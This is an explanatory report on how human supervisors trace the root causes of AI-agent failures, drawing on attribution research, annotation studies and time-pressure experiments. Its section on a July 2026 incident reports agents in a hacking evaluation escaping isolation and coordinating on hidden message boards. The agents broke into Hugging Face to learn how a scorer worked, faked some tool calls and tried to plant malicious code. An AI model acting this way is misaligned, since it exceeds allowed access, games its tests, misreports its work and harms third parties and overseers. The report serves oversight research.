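# Tracing the root cause of AI-agent failures under time pressure: what human supervisors can do and which aids help

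## What it means to find the cause of an agent failure

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions over many steps. It might search the web, open a file, run code or send an email, then use the result to choose its next action. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles work on one task and pass messages or results to each other. Often one of them, the orchestrator, plans the work and instructs the others.

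A trace is the record of a run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes each step of a trace as holding the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned. Coding agents that work on a reported software problem often need more than 40 steps, and the failed runs collected in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) range from 5 to 130 steps. Failure attribution is the task of working out which agent and which step were responsible for a failure. In this report, that task falls to the supervisor, the person who answers for the system's work and can stop, correct or overrule it.

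### Noticing, stopping and tracing

A supervisor with a failing system has to notice the failure, stop it and trace it. Noticing means deciding that something is wrong, sometimes when the run appears to have finished successfully. Stopping means limiting the damage, for example by holding back an email, cancelling an order or restoring a database. Tracing means finding where the failure came from.

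Stopping an error from taking effect and preventing it from recurring require different information. A supervisor can hold back a wrong quote knowing only that it is wrong, but has to know which step produced the error to keep the next quote from going wrong in the same way. Huo and colleagues advise organisations to settle, before they deploy an agent, which of its decisions a person must review first and how to roll back the rest, and none of that depends on a diagnosis. So under a deadline, a supervisor can usually stop an error from taking effect before finding its cause.

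Some evidence from AI models suggests that tracing a failure and stopping it are also different skills. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gave four models the same 62 failed runs in two forms. In one, the model saw the whole run, knew that it had failed, and could replace any single action. In the other, the model watched the run unfold without knowing the ending and could replace one action just before an irreversible step such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points after the fact and by 30.6 live. The other three models showed no detectable difference between the two forms. A difference in one model out of four is weak support for a general rule, and no human supervisors took part.

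### Cause, symptom and blame

The step where the harm happens is easy to find but often isn't the root cause. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call moves the money, but it only carries out a decision from one step earlier. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes the step that introduces an error from the later steps that execute it, pass it on or expose it. The later steps are symptoms of the introducing step, which is the root cause.

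An early flaw is not necessarily the root cause either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, describe an agent whose search returns incomplete results. A later agent can notice the gap and search again, so the incomplete search alone need not make the run fail. If an agent instead invents the missing content, the others have little reason to doubt it, and the invented content stays in the reasoning until the end.

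Blaming an agent is different from finding the cause of a failure. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to name one agent for every failure, even if no agent had made an obvious mistake, and to pick the one with the most serious mistake if several had erred. A dataset that needs one answer per run more or less requires this instruction, but it means an agent gets blamed whether or not the failure has a single cause. The choice can also depend on how the annotator thinks the work should have been done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an analyst who expects the agents to search the web first will fault a different step from one who would have accepted starting with code.

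### The decisive error

Zhang and colleagues test whether a mistake caused the failure by asking whether the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly at that point.

In their notation, τ is the whole run, a sequence of states and actions, and exactly one agent acts at each step. The pair (i, t) stands for a mistake by agent i at step t. The outcome is Z(τ), which equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. (Failure counts as 1 here, which is easy to misread.) The intervention on (i, t) leaves everything before step t as it was, replaces the mistaken action with a correct one, and adjusts the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness". Call the resulting run τ′. The indicator Δ then records whether the correction turned failure into success:

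Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0.

A mistake with Δ = 1 is a decisive error. If a run contains several, the definition selects the earliest one, which has the smallest t. The agent that made that error is the failure-responsible agent.

The definition depends heavily on what it assumes about later actions. Zhang and colleagues assume that everybody does their work properly after the correction, which this report calls perfect continuation. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also looks for the earliest step whose correction reverses the failure, but in its formal statement the run continues from the corrected action under the same policies, so the agents keep their habits and weaknesses. This report calls that same-agent continuation. It also happens in a replay, where someone restores a real run to an earlier state and lets it go on. In Canale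 and Soulis's experiments, the original agent takes over again after the corrected action and can repeat its mistake.

### An example: the wrong quote

Suppose a customer asks for a quote on 200 valves, which now cost €13.10 each. At step 3 a research agent fetches an old price list that gives €12.40. At step 6 a calculating agent, which always rounds unit prices down to whole euros, multiplies €12 by 200. At step 9 a writing agent copies the total into an email and sends it. Nobody rereads the price list. The quote is €2,400 but should have been €2,620.

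| Correction | Total if every later step is right | Total if the same agents carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 only | €2,620 | €2,600 |
| Step 6 only | €2,480 | €2,480 |
| Steps 3 and 6 | €2,620 | €2,620 |

With perfect continuation, step 3 is the decisive error, because correcting it gives the calculating agent the new list, the agent does the sum properly, and the quote is right. Correcting step 6 does not help, because the arithmetic still starts from the old price. With same-agent continuation, there is no decisive error. If step 3 is corrected, the calculating agent gets the new list but rounds €13.10 down to €13, and the quote is €20 too low. Step 9 is not the decisive error either, because the writing agent correctly passed on what it had.

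So the same run has one root cause or none, depending on how we assume it continues after the repair, which the term "decisive error" doesn't specify. Perfect continuation helps a supervisor find where the work first went wrong. Same-agent continuation is closer to the practical question of whether one repair is enough for the current system to produce a correct quote. Here it isn't, because both agents need attention.

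Taken literally, perfect continuation means that everything after a correction goes right. Correcting the first mistake would then rescue any run in which the task was still possible, however trivial the mistake. If the research agent had also misspelt a word in a private note at step 2, step 2 would become the decisive error. Annotators presumably do not work like that, and they are told to choose the agent with the most serious mistake. If so, their labels follow a somewhat different rule from the formula, which selects the earliest mistake.

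Xia and colleagues allow for runs that no single correction would rescue, and define a decisive step only for runs that at least one would. When none would, Wang and colleagues choose the correction that reduces the failure most. In the example, that means correcting step 3, which leaves the quote €20 short, rather than step 6, which leaves it €140 short. This method works only if the size of the failure can be measured. If the quote is scored only as right or wrong, neither correction reduces the failure.

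Conversely, some failures happen only when two mistakes combine, so correcting either one would prevent the failure, and both pass the test. Choosing the earlier mistake is then a convention. Shah instead looks for the last step at which a fresh decision could still save the run.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failed runs of customer-service agents for a "point of no return", a step after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. They found such a step in 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, while the goal was still within reach. The share ranged from about 2% on retail tasks to nearly 40% on airline tasks, and a point of no return is a stricter notion than a decisive error, so the 11% does not carry over to agent failures in general. Still, a supervisor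 who assumes that every failure has a moment where it went wrong will sometimes look for one that does not exist.

Finding a step where a correction works is not quite the same as finding the cause. If someone who knew the right total typed it into the email at step 9, the customer would get a correct quote, but the price list would still be out of date. Canale and Soulis note that their score rewards an effective intervention, which may or may not be at the earliest cause.

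All of these definitions concern what would have happened if something in the run had been different, but a trace records only what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that researchers define causes by an intervention but often assign them by reading. Zhang and colleagues' labels come from three experts who each spent between 23 and 31 hours going through the logs, and Xia and colleagues' AI judge reasons about the corrected run without executing it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading alone cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred in the same run. Their logic seems right. Reading is still useful, because a careful reader can often see that a number in the final email came from a particular file, but a cause identified this way is a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

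### Why agents are harder to trace than ordinary programs

When an ordinary program fails, it often stops and prints an error message with a line number, but agents often fail without an error message. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, 75.17% of failures were silent, meaning the run ended with a plausible answer that was wrong or unusable, and only someone who inspected the output would have noticed. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examined bug reports from users of agent software and found that silent errors were the largest group of symptoms, with 108 reports. Users noticed these errors only by going through the run by hand or comparing the agent's account of its steps with its actual tool calls.

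The fault can enter through a tool that appears to work. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes an agent that asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions and receives a well-formed reply with a success status code but the wrong number. The old price list is the same kind of failure, since the file opens normally and the prices look plausible. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in one working agent system, uses the term "fail-plausible" for cases where the person watching gets a convincing false signal instead of an error. The faults that took longest to discover were at the joins between parts of the system, such as between the code repository and the deployed version. Failure attribution in the strict sense would miss such a fault because no agent or step is to blame.

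Early mistakes also surface late. Huo and colleagues describe a run of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have been based on it. This is an illustration, not a measurement. Reading backwards from the bad result can take so long because every step in between may be a reasonable response to what came before.

After one agent makes a mistake, other agents work on the same material and may repair or hide it. If one repairs it, even a glaring error at step 4 has nothing to do with the failure. The writing agent hides a mistake when it puts a wrong total into a tidy email without showing the calculation. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) therefore uses diagnosis prompts that have the model check two things about each candidate mistake: whether the agents really repaired it later in the run, and whether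 its effects continue without a gap up to the bad result. A human reader could check the same two things.

Finally, programmers usually hunt a bug by making it happen again, but this may not work with agents because their runs do not always repeat exactly. Shah notes that hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because tiny rounding differences depend on how the provider groups requests. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed does replay exactly, but many systems do not use one. The software around the model can also behave differently on replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this without a language model by restoring saved states and comparing what followed with the original run. All the restored states matched the originals on a checksum, but at the higher of two simulated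 tool-failure rates, 20 of 24 diverged because the saved copy lacked the position of the random-number generator. The final grade did not change in any of them, but the result shows that a matching checksum does not guarantee an exact replay.

A successful second attempt is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor has found the cause of a failure. Canale and Soulis selected runs that failed reliably, restarted them at a random step and left the agent's original action in place. The agent still succeeded in 27.7% of the continuations. A supervisor who had changed an instruction before such a restart could easily have credited the change with the success.

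## How long tracing takes and how far people agree

Most of the evidence on how long people need to trace an agent failure comes from researchers building datasets. They gave failed runs to experts, asked where each run had gone wrong, and added up the hours. The experts apparently had no deadline, so the results show roughly what people can do without time pressure. The rest here comes from a real incident in July 2026, which took investigators weeks to reconstruct.

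### About half an hour per run

Zhang and colleagues built their dataset, Who&When, from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a particular question. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that can browse the web and work with files. Three experts on AI agents named the responsible agent and the decisive error in each run. This took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, a total of 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per run.

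Some of this work requires looking outside the trace. If an agent had searched the web without finding the answer, the annotator had to open the pages in its browser history to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. A supervisor in a hurry will probably skip this check, and without it the two explanations can look the same in the log.

The average probably understates the time for long runs. Zhang and colleagues used only 30 questions from GAIA, a public test for AI assistants, with Magentic-One because its long logs were laborious to annotate. In and colleagues give separate figures for long and short runs in their own dataset, MP-Bench. Each expert needed about 31 minutes for a run of Magentic-One, which had 33 steps on average, and about 14 minutes for a run of an automatically assembled system, which had 8. The Magentic-One runs had about four times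 as many steps but took only a little over twice as long, presumably because the reader has to understand the task first, however short the run is. If we extend a straight line through these two averages, a run of 130 steps, the longest in Who&When, would take more than an hour and a half. This estimate is rough because it relies on two averages from different kinds of system, but tracing can clearly take more than half an hour.

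The two teams also set different tasks. Zhang and colleagues asked their experts to name one agent and one step per run, while In and colleagues asked theirs to judge every step and explain each fault they marked. Neither team tested whether taking longer improved the experts' answers. All the experts were reading runs of systems they did not operate. A supervisor who knows the system well might be faster, but neither team measured this.

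### What a consensus label is worth

Zhang and colleagues labelled the runs in three rounds. They first divided the runs equally among three experts, with one expert labelling each run. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. In the second round, all three discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. In the third, each expert checked another's labels to make sure they were applying the same standards, and they discussed any discrepancy until they agreed.

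*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later dataset of the same kind, uses almost the same procedure and reports that all its final labels are unanimous. The annotators finalised a label only once they all agreed, so the labels would be unanimous however much they had disagreed at the start.

The confident labels, which make up 70% to 85% of each expert's share, are also somewhat suspect because the second expert checked an existing answer instead of reading the run afresh. People seem to agree much more readily when they check an answer than when they look for one. In *MASIF* (2026), a study of faults that can occur in successful as well as failed runs, two people independently reviewed 45 traces in which an AI model had already marked such faults. Of the 73 marks they both reviewed, both people kept 64, and they never both rejected the same one. Between them, they also found 21 faults that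 the model had missed, but only 5 of these appeared on both people's lists.

One explanation is anchoring, staying too close to the first explanation or suggestion one sees. Another is that the model had already picked out the obvious faults and left the hard ones. The numbers are too small to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a check like Zhang and colleagues' third round should catch a plainly wrong label, but it could easily miss a better candidate that nobody had written down.

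A consensus label records what three careful people agreed on. They could all have made the same mistake because they worked from the same written guidelines, and in uncertain cases the most persuasive person may have decided the label. Nobody tested the labels with a replay. They are still the best answers available for most of these runs, but an AI method or a supervisor who names a different step is not necessarily wrong.

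### Agreement on the type of failure

People agree better when they only have to say what kind of thing went wrong and have settled beforehand what the kinds are. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, drew up a list of 14 types of failure called MAST. It includes repeating a step, stopping too early, withholding information from another agent, and checking the result incorrectly. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

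κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of judgements on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same proportion of yes and no answers but at random. Correcting for chance agreement matters because most types of failure are absent from most runs. Suppose two people each tick one type in 10% of runs, at random. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both left the box empty, and kappa will be 0. If they each still tick it in 10% of runs but agree on a little over 86% of runs, kappa is only 0.24.

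Cemri and colleagues' three annotators reached the same figure in their first round, on five traces. They then went through those traces together and revised the list of failure types, splitting, merging, adding and dropping types until they could agree on every case. Kappa was 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The headline figure of 0.88 is the average of only these last two rounds. Settling disagreements took about 10 hours over the three rounds. Each annotator had already spent more than 20 hours labelling traces for the first version of the list.

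The traces presumably did not get easier between rounds, so most of the improvement probably came from the shared definitions. A team that supervises agents therefore has reason to agree on its terms before anything goes wrong. But the improvement was measured on only a handful of traces, and the three people whose agreement rose had rewritten the definitions themselves. Cemri and colleagues later got a kappa of 0.79 on two systems they had not used to develop the list. This suggests that the definitions carry over to other systems, but a supervisor who reads them for the first time may still apply them differently.

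Other studies have found lower agreement. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had completed successive stages of working together. For the grounding stage, where a typical fault is assuming something is correct without checking it, their agreement was 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people.

Even if people always agreed on the type of failure, the supervisor would still have to find its cause. In the example of the wrong quote, two people might both tick "incorrect verification" because nobody reread the price list, but one might blame the research agent and the other the calculating agent.

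### When experts may name more than one cause

In and colleagues dropped the assumption that each failed run has a single root cause. They recruited three experts through the freelance marketplace Upwork, selecting them by interview and a trial annotation. The experts had between five and more than ten years of experience in AI. Each independently read all 289 runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure, noting why and what the agent should have done instead. This took about 346 hours in total.

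| Experts who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| Only one | 56.1% |

These shares imply that when one expert marks a step, any given colleague marks the same step slightly less than half the time.

In and colleagues take this as evidence that the answer depends on the analyst's perspective, because there are several reasonable ways to do most tasks. That probably explains part of the disagreement. But the table counts steps, not runs, and the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so they may often have agreed on the main error and differed over minor ones. The figures do not show how often the three would have chosen the same step if limited to one.

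Some of the disagreement may also come from oversight. The screening kept out people who did not understand the task, but a competent reader can still miss a fault in a log of 33 steps. In *MASIF*, the two reviewers each missed most of the faults the other listed. When only one expert marked a step, that expert may have had a different view of how the work should go, the other two may have missed a fault, or the one who marked it may have been mistaken.

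In and colleagues use the disagreement to rank the steps by how many experts marked them, and they advise developers to start with those marked most often. This seems a sensible order for someone with little time, but it favours errors that are easy to see. In the wrong quote, anyone can notice that €12.40 became €12, but the old price list looks like any other. Three readers might well all mark the rounding while only one marks the list.

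### Is the root cause only a choice?

A sceptic could go further than In and colleagues and argue that there is no root cause to find. The wrong quote went out because an old price list was still on file, because the research agent opened it, and because no other agent compared it with the current prices. If any one of these had been different, the right price could have reached the calculating agent. Someone who picks one of them as "the root cause" may be choosing based more on what they can change, or whom they want to blame, than on the failure itself.

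The sceptic is right that naming a root cause involves a choice, but the choice is limited to corrections that would rescue the run. Once we have settled how the run continues after a correction, whether that correction would rescue it is a matter of fact. Zhang and colleagues call the earliest working correction the root cause. A supervisor might prefer the one that is easiest to make, or the one that prevents the most failures in future.

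This can also settle disagreements between experts. Suppose two experts fault different steps of the same run. If each correction makes the run succeed, both experts are right and the supervisor can choose either repair. If only one does, the other expert was wrong about this run. In and colleagues collected the descriptions of ideal actions that such a test would need, but they used them to compare models with the experts and did not run the corrected actions. So nobody knows how much of the disagreement in their data comes from failures that have several causes.

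### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. On 26 August, OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which describes what happened and how the company responded. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. It carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

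| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, takes it offline and makes repairs |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents set up new message boards |
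| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face locks them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets another alert, with no visible connection to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI stops ExploitGym and links its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

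Hugging Face stopped the attack a week before OpenAI recognised that its own agents were behind it. The alert that led OpenAI to this discovery came six days after the attack ended. Finding the connection then took only about a day, because the two companies could compare their findings. OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Another 37 days passed before the detailed reports came out.

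Finding out whose agents had done it took a day once someone was asking, and most of the delay before that was in detection. Working out how and why they had done it took more than a month. OpenAI acted before it had that answer. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the main model involved by 25 July.

The events of 27 June don't fit either kind of delay well. According to OpenAI's chronology, its responders noticed the strange activity that day, traced it to an ExploitGym run, and knew about the message board. Their diagnosis was correct but incomplete, and they let the run continue. OpenAI adds that in early July the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The response lacked a judgement of how serious the activity was, so faster tracing would not have helped much.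 The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* gives a simpler account, in which nobody realised for two months what the agents were doing.

#### Who read the record

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, as well as about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens (words or word fragments). Even if each had been only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 50 hours to read one and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

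The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using roughly $400,000 in free credits. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked samples by hand, but a message or a snippet of reasoning was hard to interpret without a lot of the surrounding text. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

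The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The Indian Express reports that Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". One analysis agent described another agent's attempt to slip a malicious change into a private code repository without making clear that the attempt was malicious or deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators, although they saw no sign of it.

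METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI. The human readers also made mistakes. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project, when it was actually the name of an agent.

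The record also had gaps. METR estimates that the record included a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of their own tool calls. The fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they mean a supervisor cannot always assume a trace shows what an agent really did.

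#### What the investigators could and could not establish

METR could trace particular discoveries to particular agents, including the one that started the main message board. But the term "decisive error" does not fit this case well. Other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, and more than 50 agents joined the main one within hours of its first message. If its founder had never posted, another agent would probably have started one. Roughly 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack, so correcting one step by one agent would quite possibly have changed nothing.

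The two reports point to conditions that affected many agents at once. Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents could reach one another through a shared service, and tens of thousands of them ran in parallel, some for days. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent. The company had also switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability.

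OpenAI's repairs in early July were an unplanned test of one correction. The company closed the routes that agents had used to take over the internal service in June, replaced the service and wiped the messages. Those routes had been a real cause of the takeover. But the agents still had their reasons for looking for a way around the restrictions, and within about a day of the restart they had found new ways to communicate. The case illustrates the sceptic's point about necessary conditions, but it also supports the reply, because a reasonable correction did not prevent the next failure.

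The explanation of what the agents were looking for also changed over the summer. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. A month later METR concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but believed that a scorer would check how they had got them. Most of the attack, in METR's view, was a search for clues about how that scorer worked. OpenAI's report of the same day still describes agents looking for material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Both accounts could be true of different agents. But someone who had responded to the July explanation by securing the answers better would have missed what METR considers the main motive.

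It is less clear how the model came to behave like this. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training and the company's own response. Nearly all the transcripts METR read dated from 7 July or later. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents. They would be able to run the models involved and examine the training data to find out what in the training had produced the behaviour. METR also does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

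## What a time limit does to diagnosis

A supervisor who has 15 minutes to explain a failed run may not have time to read its log. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), which tests a tool for rewinding agent runs, describes two failed runs of Magentic-One, the five-agent team that also appears in Who&When. Their logs contained 6,368 and 7,230 words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300.

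| Reading speed (words a minute) | Minutes to read the shorter log once | Minutes to read the longer log once |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | 36 | 41 |
| 238 | 27 | 30 |
| 300 | 21 | 24 |

In 15 minutes, an average reader reads 3,570 words, which is 56% of the shorter log and 49% of the longer one. In 30 seconds, the time players of one naval game had for each decision, the same reader reads 119 words, or about 2% of either log. These figures are probably optimistic because Brysbaert's estimate is for ordinary prose, while agent logs are full of code, web addresses and tool output. They also exclude time for thinking or for opening the web pages an agent visited.

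Reading faster is unlikely to help much. Brysbaert cites a review which found that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. He also finds no evidence that readers can choose between several speeds, except that they can scan a text for something instead of reading it. By one older estimate, people scan for a particular word at 650 words a minute, so a supervisor would need about 10 or 11 minutes to scan either log. But scanning only helps someone who knows what to look for. In the example of the wrong quote, a supervisor could scan for "€2,400" and find the step that produced it, but the old price list would not stand out.

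So a supervisor with a deadline has to choose which part of the log to read, and that choice can determine the diagnosis. Someone who reads the log of the quote run backwards from the email finds the rounding fault at step 6 before the old price list at step 3. If they stop at the first fault, they will correct the rounding and send a quote that is still €140 too low. In Huo and colleagues' illustration, a mistake at step 7 surfaces at step 50. A supervisor who reads backwards from step 50 and gets through half the steps will stop around step 25 and miss the mistake.

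### AI advice under a timer

An AI model's suggestion of where to look becomes more attractive when there is no time to read the whole log. Two experiments measured how a time limit changes the way people use AI advice. Neither involved reading a trace or locating a faulty agent, so any conclusion about tracing drawn from them is an inference.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues recruited people online to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one, which worked but treated fewer symptoms, scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. An AI adviser recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short reason each time.

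In the second and larger of the two experiments, 316 people each had 20 minutes to solve as many puzzles as they could. Some saw the advice together with the puzzle. Others had to give their own answer first and could change it once they saw the advice. A third group got a random mixture of the two, and a small group got no advice. About half the participants also saw timers, including a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. When the countdown ran out, the numbers turned red and went below zero, but participants could still answer.

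| Advice | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timer | Score, without and with timer | Share of flawed advice followed, without and with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Before own answer | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| After own answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.36 → 0.44 |

The last column shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when the AI's answer was wrong or second-best, which Swaroop and colleagues call overreliance. When people saw the AI's advice first, the timer raised overreliance from 41% to 59%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. When people answered before seeing the advice, it rose less, from 36% to 44%, but under the timer they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than people who saw the advice at once.

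The extra overreliance hardly affected the scores. Only 40% of the advice was flawed, so with an increase of 18 percentage points, people copied flawed advice on an additional 7% or so of all puzzles, and half of the flawed advice still earned half a point. The same overreliance would have lowered scores more if the adviser had been wrong more often. People who had a timer and no advice scored only 0.51, well below the 0.70 that the AI would have scored alone. That group had only about 20 people, but the gap is large. Following a fairly good adviser can be a sensible choice for someone short of time.

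The first experiment had less clear results. Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people work in four five-minute blocks, with the timer on in every other block, and found no significant rise in overreliance when the advice came first. People who had worked under the timer kept up their fast pace after it disappeared, which made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare, so the researchers ran the second experiment. If supervisors behave the same way, a team that works to tight deadlines all week may also hurry through a review that has no deadline.

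Some people copied flawed advice much more than others, and those who did so in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis, the frequent copiers scored about 55% on hard puzzles under the timer when the advice came first, and about 70% when they had to answer first. The others gained nothing from answering first. The subgroup was small, but the result suggests that requiring supervisors to decide before seeing the AI's answer might help some and only slow others down.

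A time limit can also make people rely less on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people answered first, then saw the AI's advice, and usually relied on it less when they had less time to reconsider. Both results fit anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they have, whether it is the AI's or their own, and adjust away from it less when they have less time.

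#### Pathologists with ten seconds

The other experiment tested experts on a version of their normal work. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred after three-quarters of that time.

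Measured reliance was the distance an expert moved from the first estimate, divided by that distance plus the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. If an expert first said 40%, the AI said 60% and the expert ended at 50%, reliance was 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. It averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the measure also counts movement away from the AI's estimate. An expert who went from 40% to 30% when the AI said 60% would still score 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25. So if the countdown made the estimates less steady, measured reliance could rise even if no expert gave the AI's estimate more weight.

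Rosbach and colleagues mainly studied confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits what one already believes. They looked at cases where the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction. The further the AI's estimate was from the expert's first estimate, the further the expert's final estimate was from the AI's. The slope was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. They conclude that time pressure appeared to weaken confirmation bias, the opposite of what they had expected.

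This conclusion seems doubtful. Suppose an expert always gives the AI's estimate a weight of w and their own first estimate a weight of 1 − w, however far apart the two are. The distance between the final estimate and the AI's is then 1 − w times the original distance, so the slope is 1 − w. A rise in w from 0.35 to 0.44 would reduce the slope from 0.65 to 0.56 without any change in confirmation bias. Rosbach and colleagues recognise that a fixed weight could produce such a slope. In a second analysis, they found that experts gave the AI more weight when its estimate was close to their own (0.60) than when it was far away (0.43), but they pooled the timed and untimed cases. Experts did still rely on the AI slightly more under the countdown, which is the same direction as in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment.

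#### From puzzles to traces

The problem is probably worse in tracing than in either task, because a suggestion can take far longer to check. The alien puzzles fitted on one screen, and anyone could check the AI's reason against the rules in under a minute. To check a suggestion such as "the error is at step 3", the supervisor has to follow the consequences of step 3 through the rest of the run. A supervisor who can't do that in the time available can only accept the suggestion, ignore it or treat it as unconfirmed.

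Answering first added 14 seconds to a puzzle, but forming an independent view of a failed run might use up all the available time. One compromise is to look at the bad result and the few steps before it, write down a suspected cause, and only then open the AI's diagnosis. Nobody in these experiments tried that, and a cause chosen so quickly could itself anchor the supervisor's judgment.

### The chance of not finding the cause in time

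Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have long had to estimate whether operators will understand a fault before it does damage. This is part of human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make errors in a particular task. Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted an early guide to it, the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

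One of the field's tools is the time-reliability curve. Let T be the number of minutes that a crew needs, from the first sign of trouble, to reach the correct diagnosis. T varies from crew to crew and from one event to the next. The curve shows, for every time t, the chance that the crew has not got there yet:

p(t) = P(T > t)

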